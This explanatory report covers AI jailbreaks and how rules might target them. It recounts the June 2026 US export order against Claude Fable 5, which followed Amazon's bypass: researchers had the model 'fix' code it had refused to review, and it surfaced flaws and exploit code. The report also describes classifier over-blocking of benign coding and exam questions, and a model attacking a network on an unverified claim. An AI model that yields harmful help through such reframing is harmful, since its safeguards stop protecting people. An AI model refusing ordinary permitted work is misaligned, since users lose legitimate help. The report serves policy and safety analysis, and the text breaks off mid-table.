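# Can rules against AI jailbreaks separate dangerous requests from security and research work?

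## What a jailbreak is and what a rule against it could target

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets past the safeguards its developer uses to try to stop it from giving harmful help. Most of these models are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write code and increasingly operate other software. A jailbreak breaches the developer's policy but does not necessarily break any law.

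Lawmakers, agencies and companies have begun to treat jailbreaks as a harm to regulate. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Claude models after it learned of a reported jailbreak. Cybersecurity defenders object that they send models many of the same requests as attackers do, and that safety testers use the same bypasses, an overlap that any rule has to deal with.

### How developers restrict a hosted model

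Most people use the strongest models over the internet, on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer of such a hosted model can inspect requests and answers as they pass and change the safeguards from one day to the next.

The first safeguard is refusal training. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review in May 2026, reports that before this training a model will, with some coaxing, explain how to buy illegal firearms online or make dangerous substances from household items. Developers show the model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and it learns to refuse similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, said in a 2025 report that this training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capability. Jailbreaks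 are possible because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks the conversation as it happens and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. A stricter setting lets fewer harmful requests through but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately chose to err on the strict side, so its classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign.

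Some misuse only shows up over time, so developers look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban accounts that break the terms of service. Anthropic discovered this way that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Experts cited by The Spokesman-Review say monitoring is also flawed, because companies must watch an enormous volume of activity and are wary of shutting out legitimate users.

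Developers can also limit who gets which model. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In a medical example from the Frontier Model Forum, a developer might let verified vaccine researchers use a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research group GovAI, adds two pre-release practices, filtering the training data and evaluating the finished model.

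A jailbreak generally puts a forbidden request into a form that the safeguards fail to recognise. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that, with such safeguards, "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." A jailbreak may get past the refusal training but be caught by a classifier, or it may get past both and the user may lose their account a week later.

None of this carries over well to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users who run their own copies can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot fix copies it doesn't host. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accordingly recorded much less progress in defending these models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Rules about jailbreaks mostly affect hosted models, and anyone a hosted model refuses can try an open-weight one.

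### From the bypass to the harm

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful ones. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it got with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI's records of how much work each jailbreak took suggest that safeguards can still slow attackers down. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours to break the second, which required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Outside biology, it often found jailbreaks much more easily. This unevenness seems to have lasted into 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026),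 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (the most advanced ones) by combining simple public techniques.

A successful jailbreak does not always lead to harm. The model's answer may be wrong, or the person who asked may lack the skill to use it, and for both reasons AISI cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk. Microsoft similarly says an incident should be judged by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone, according to Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026). Fewer steps separate a jailbreak from harm when the model can read company records or run programs, because the bypass may then lead directly to an action.

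Some people clearly intend to use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks.

A user can also get harmful help without a jailbreak. AISI's testers found that safeguards covered some kinds of request so unevenly that models answered certain malicious ones outright. A rule that applies only to bypasses would miss these cases.

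### Requests that serve both sides

Something is dual use if it is useful for both protection and attack, or for both research and harm. The clearest cases come from computer security, and describing them requires three terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its makers never intended. Suppose an online shop's search box returns other customers' addresses when someone types in an unusual entry. The vulnerability is the mistake in the shop's code. An exploit is the entry that takes advantage of the mistake, or a program that sends that entry. A proof of concept is an exploit cut down to a demonstration. It might fetch one dummy record, enough to convince the shop's engineers that the flaw is real and show them where to fix it.

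A defender and an attacker can both start by asking an AI to search code for flaws. Anthropic uses this example to explain dual use in its July 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards. It wants defenders to scan their own code, but the same scan could be the first step of a cyberattack. A rule that allowed scanning but banned writing exploits would also block legitimate work, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, routinely develop exploits, and even a proof of concept is a small exploit. The jailbreak report that led to the June 2026 export controls concerned this kind of material, a set of vulnerabilities and one piece of demonstration code.

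Even purely defensive work can help attackers, who sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a patch. Anthropic notes that security professionals have long accepted this risk because they judge that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of training data about biological sequences and pathogens. A model trained on this data can help develop vaccines and understand disease, but it might also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers could try to filter out such data before training, but the Forum expects that removing all of it would make models far less useful for legitimate science, medicine and security.

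The overlap is probably wider in some fields than in others. AISI suggests that categories of misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against without hindering useful work, and it has seen safeguards improve most against biological misuse. Requests about software flaws are harder to sort because so many of them could be innocent. In April 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a network based on an unverified claim about the user's purpose. Closing that gap might have stopped hackers, but might equally have stopped companies from testing their own defences. The gap was still open when The Spokesman-Review ran its article, weeks after LayerX had told Anthropic about it.

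### Why researchers jailbreak models

Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it to find its weaknesses. AISI's staff do this by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. They probably could not learn whether a safeguard holds any other way. They cannot infer it from a model's general ability, because AISI found almost no relation between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean that the scores fully predicted resistance).

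Much of this work measures how well models resist jailbreaks. The industry group MLCommons tested 39 models and found that none did as well under jailbreak attack as in normal use. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model that refused every request would score well on tests like these but be useless. The benchmark *FORTRESS* (2025) therefore pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a benign version to measure how often a model also refuses legitimate requests.

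Researchers also jailbreak models to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that many provide no proper channel for reporting one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

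A last reason is to check developers' claims. Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements may well be right, but the public heard them from Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers, who grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, have a reason to understate it because successful attacks embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks, so they have an interest here too. To check independently, outsiders have to attempt the jailbreak themselves, but probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and a careful researcher may look much like an attacker in the developer's logs.

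### Six things a rule could look at

A lawmaker or company that wants to act against jailbreaks can choose from at least six targets, and whoever applies the rule needs to know different things for each.

1. The act of bypassing. A regulator would have to know what the safeguard was there to block and whether the user got past it deliberately. It would not need to show that any harm followed, but on this test alone AISI's red-teamers are offenders.

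2. The content of the output. Here the regulator would have to know what the model produced and whether it would really help someone to do damage, which often takes a specialist to judge.

3. The identity of the user. The regulator, or the developer on its behalf, would have to know who is at the keyboard. This is harder than it sounds. When the June 2026 order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone.

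4. The user's purpose. A regulator would have to know what the user means to do with the answer, and at the moment of the request the only evidence may be the user's own word. A client's written permission to test a network is better evidence, provided that someone checks it.

5. The severity of the result. A regulator would have to know how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already within reach. The comparison shifts as other tools improve, a point that Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* makes about the rating scale that the Frontier Model Forum put out for comment in November 2026.

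6. The developer's duty to resist bypass. A regulator would have to know how much effort it takes to break the safeguards and how much resistance it can reasonably demand. The demand can hardly be for perfection: Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

A rule may combine several of these targets. It could forbid a certain kind of output except to users whose identity and authorisation someone has checked, or excuse a bypass by a tester who reports it promptly. Each addition requires the regulator to establish another fact, which it could get wrong. It remains an open question whether any of the six targets, alone or in combination, would catch dangerous requests without also catching legitimate work.

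## The June 2026 US export order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Within hours, nobody could use either model. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised closer cooperation.

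### From release to shutdown

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework was not due until August. Anthropic had told the government about its release plan several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

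On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had refused to review some code for security problems, but it found the flaws when the researchers asked it to repair the code, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Three days after the shutdown, Kahn (2026) wrote in *'Fix this code'* that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first told Anthropic.

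Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further explanation. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence to export the models to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut everyone out of both models, though its other models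 stayed available.

### How answering a prompt could count as an export

Export controls are rules on what US companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers them, can privately inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Anthropic received one of these "is informed" letters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

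Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

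Technology can count as exported without leaving the United States. If a US company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa, the rules treat this as an export to India, presumably because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

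A deemed export only happens if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreigner, and answering a prompt probably does not do this, because a Fable user sees the reply but never the model's parameters or code. BIS had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website. It also cites a bill pending in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

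Commerce could argue that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival developer can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules exempt compiled programs from deemed exports even though engineers can, with difficulty, work back from them to the source code. Commerce could also draw on a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single model response might be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no such items.

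The government has a stronger case when it comes to employees who handle the parameters, since anyone who has those has the working model. Mayer Brown also thinks that the models' reported offensive abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that provision to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

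Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Nationality is a poor predictor of how someone will use a model. Under the order as written, an American criminal who knew the technique could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian security engineer on a work visa in New York could not.

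### The government's case

The administration was afraid of the underlying model that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn provides some outside support, reporting that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated environments in which AISI tests hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the general public, but a company with billions at stake in Anthropic's success was now reporting a way through them. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could get through the safeguards within days of the release, foreign adversaries probably could too.

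David Sacks, the administration's former AI "czar" and now co-chair of the president's science advisory council, publicly defended the order on 13 June. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to either fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to IAPP's *The global implications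 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Sacks was passing on what he had heard from people inside and outside government, so his post is not quite an official statement, but it fits what officials told reporters. These accounts describe a request to deal with one reported bypass, not a demand for a model that nobody could jailbreak.

Anthropic probably could not have fixed the fault within the 90 minutes that its source describes, since it redeployed Fable 5 with a retrained classifier only at the end of June. That left it to pause the model or refuse, and it refused. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the affair. That may be right, and a pause of a few days would have disrupted customers less than the shutdown did. But Anthropic says nobody had explained the threat to it.

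Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports one official saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. No patch to Fable 5 could meet that condition. Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported suspicion in the White House that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy it through distillation. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

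The order also covered Mythos 5, although only vetted partners could use it. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the order included both models. The administration was probably worried about the spread of the capability at least as much as about the bypass that Amazon had found. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, came close to saying this when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

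### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order that the technique had found a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It did not mention the code demonstrating an exploit until its fuller account of 30 June. The omission was notable because, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, those concerns centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept.

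According to the 30 June account, Anthropic's tests found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also names eight models that it tested on the demonstration exploit, all of which could produce it: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. An attacker could therefore have got the results in Amazon's report from Kimi K2.7, which US export orders do not apply to.

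These tests were narrower than the government's concern. The flaws were easy enough for weaker models to find, so the tests cannot show what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same technique on much harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, agreed. He said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that nobody can give Fable the entire Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon does not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

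Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had a lot at stake because investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison.

Anthropic privately gave a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. Moussouris runs the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. She believed she was the only outside expert to have seen the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws on purpose. After Fable 5 produced its repairs, the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the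 patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, since defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. The test scripts may well be what Anthropic calls a demonstration of an exploit, because one way to check a patch is to try the attack.

Moussouris was less consistent on whether this was a jailbreak. In her blog post, she denied that it was a guardrail bypass. But she told TechCrunch, in remarks that appear in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the method was a bypass technique, and that other models often didn't need one because they would not refuse the plain request. The second description fits the facts better because Fable 5 had refused. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic's new classifier later blocked the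 technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests, so she was too pessimistic about the fix but right that it would make the model less useful to defenders.

The case for the report's importance rests on Kahn's point that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's software. But this is equally true of every model that repairs code, including those the government did not restrict.

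Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She had previously helped renegotiate a 2013 export control whose wording accidentally covered defensive work.

Stamos, now at the security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind, and that models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same code review. They did not oppose regulation itself, but wanted it to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

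The long list of signatories shows the government what many defenders wanted, but it does little to confirm Anthropic's account of the report, because Moussouris says that the colleagues who signed had not read the report. The signatories also call Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. SC Media reports criticism of the letter from two people in the industry. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, found the letter's statements contradictory and noted that most defenders could not get access to Mythos anyway.

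The most useful evidence would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of both Fable 5's original safeguards and the changed ones. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists had a favourable view of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But Anthropic does not say whether the researchers reached their view before or after 12 June, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap.

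### Bad blood between Anthropic and the administration

The dispute followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the federal government. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and had opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours tighter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to the company, and he questioned whether objective security concerns had motivated the order.

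Some of what the administration's side told reporters also supports this. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that bringing in Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", had not helped. The source said the same of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, vouching for her analysis. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the problem.

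Sacks rejected any link to the earlier disputes, and there is evidence to support him. Amazon and at least five other companies raised the alarm, and none of them needed to invent a dispute with Anthropic for the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic, however, received an order with penalties attached rather than a request.

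The bad relations may well explain why a disagreement over a modest finding ended in a shutdown within a day, though they probably did not create the concern. Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as its code. Other developers would struggle to plan around a rule that depends on how much officials trust the company.

### How the controls ended

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under export control. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government's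 concern was knowing who the users were.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up with the wrong users. In a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by Sobhan, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

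Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff on hand. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry-wide standard. Separately, it had begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is unclear which of these steps, if any, led officials to reverse the decision, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish the reason.

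Many of these commitments resemble steps that the executive order of 2 June had made voluntary for developers. That order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them, but critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) saw the export controls imposed ten days later as a licensing regime. The controls do not formally contradict the order, because the clause limits only that section and leaves the government's existing export powers intact, but their effect on developers may be much the same as that of a mandatory licence. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary route.

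### Whether the same standard would halt every release

Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model over a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Whether this is right depends on the standard the government applied, which Lutnick's letter did little to clarify. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The regulation it cited contains a test, an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, but Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

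On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had evaluated other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The closest thing to a published threshold came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and that no other model was yet that capable.

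If a single narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, Anthropic's prediction would be about right. AISI has broken every system it tested, so no developer could meet that standard for long, and Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models.

Officials described a narrower standard, which applied when a model was at Mythos's level, someone had reported a specific bypass, and the developer would neither fix it promptly nor pause. In June 2026 this applied to one company, which was able to satisfy the government within three weeks. The government also accepted a fix that stops slightly less than 100% of attempts with one technique and does nothing against undiscovered techniques. Anthropic's argument therefore overstates what happened, but it becomes stronger as more developers reach Mythos's level. They would probably still release their models, but any new jailbreak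 report could then take a model offline for everybody for days or weeks.

Even on this narrower reading, the standard does not depend on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass added nothing for the flaws in Amazon's report.

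## Fable 5's cyber filter and sorting requests by content

The classifiers that Anthropic retrained during the June dispute sort requests by content, meaning the task and the answer it would produce. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what it wants them to block and allow. According to SC Media, the filter first screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request) for signs of misuse, then uses a classifier. If the filter blocks a cyber request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

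### Four categories of security work

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's list | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
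| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; log analysis; reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

Anthropic decides which uses to prohibit by comparing how much they help attackers with how much they help defenders. It bans ransomware and malware development because they help attackers far more. Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques. For example, they regularly practise evading detection, which is one way to test their own alarms. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway, because the potential harm is high and real attackers often use these techniques. It says it may add or remove prohibited uses over time.

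High-risk dual use covers a penetration tester's daily work, such as breaking in by an unexpected route, moving from one machine to the next or writing an exploit. This work is risky because testers imitate attackers, but a valid security assessment often requires it.

For finding vulnerabilities, the boundary between high-risk and low-risk work depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. That makes sense, but the difficulty of finding a flaw is not part of the request. Two engineers could send Fable 5 the same sentence with different code attached, and only one program might contain a flaw that no other model could find. Nobody would know which program until the flaw was found. The classifiers also check answers, so they could in principle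 catch the flaw then, but they would have to judge how hard it had been to find.

Low-risk work tends to be defensive, and Anthropic sees little or no chance of abuse in the benign category. Here, too, similar requests can fall into very different categories. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is classed as benign and debugging it is prohibited, even though both requests may include the same code.

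### Where content stops deciding

Anthropic says that context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier cannot determine either from the conversation alone, because a tester with a signed contract and an intruder without one may send the same words about the same network. Anthropic therefore blocks both until it has better ways to check who its users are.

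The reason a user gives for a request may be a lie. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) compared two requests to gather files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

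Linder and colleagues, who mostly work at the security firm Irregular and received part of their funding from AISI, propose ignoring the stated purpose altogether. Experts would instead rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the task requires
- how far the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such a request

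These ratings can distinguish between requests that a ban on a whole topic would treat the same. Checking a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants an exploit for each flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user also wants it to find targets and run the exploits against them, the model does nearly everything. The rating can also depend on the device. The experts rated a request to make software start automatically on a Windows computer as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, but rated almost the same request for a Cisco network device as medium-risk and quite uncommon.

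However, the experts sometimes disagreed on the ratings, and Linder and colleagues call the estimates of legitimate frequency highly subjective. They have not built a system that assigns the ratings automatically, and they leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The tester and the intruder would get the same score even if the ratings were perfect.

### The safety margin and the retrained classifier

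A classifier will misjudge some requests however carefully its developer defines the categories. Anthropic allows for this with a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material that Anthropic blocked only out of caution, and would have to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in June, when Amazon's technique unblocked only routine defensive work.

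The retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When it announced the change, Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier now flags.

The benefit is smaller than one might expect from the 99% figure, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could produce the same results in Anthropic's tests. For the material in Amazon's report, the fix therefore mostly moved the work to another capable model. The fix helps more with harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

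Users had complained about false positives before the retraining. Matt Suiche, a security veteran at the start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" was enough to get the weaker model, according to The Context (2026). Secure coding is on Anthropic's benign list, so this was an error by the company's own standard. After the retraining, it-daily's *False Positives* reported that words such as "unsafe" and "hook", both ordinary programming terms, could trigger the filter when they appeared in a prompt or project file.

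Such complaints do not show how common the errors are. At launch, Anthropic said the weaker model took over in under 5% of all sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, many of whom presumably never ask about security, so a security engineer may have run into the filter far more often. In an unreviewed test from June 2026, seconds0 found that Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, or 36%. But exam questions are not typical of what people ask, and Anthropic can retune the filter at any time.

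The strict setting seemed to stop attacks. The Hacker News reports that one outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and could not get Fable 5 to comply with any harmful one-message request about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. But Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's cyber safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect the safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so the figure is only weak evidence of whether the classifier has become better at telling requests apart. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is also more capable, and its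 filter is still more likely to trigger than that of Opus 5, a less capable model.

Fable 5.1 still hands over requests for penetration testing, exploits and vulnerability scans of compiled programs, whose source code is not available. Anthropic does not explain why it includes these scans, but defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. If that is the reason, having the source code serves as a sign that the user is authorized to test the software, though an imperfect one, because companies also need to check software they have bought from others.

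### A hypothetical filter that is wrong 2% of the time

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
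|---|---|---|
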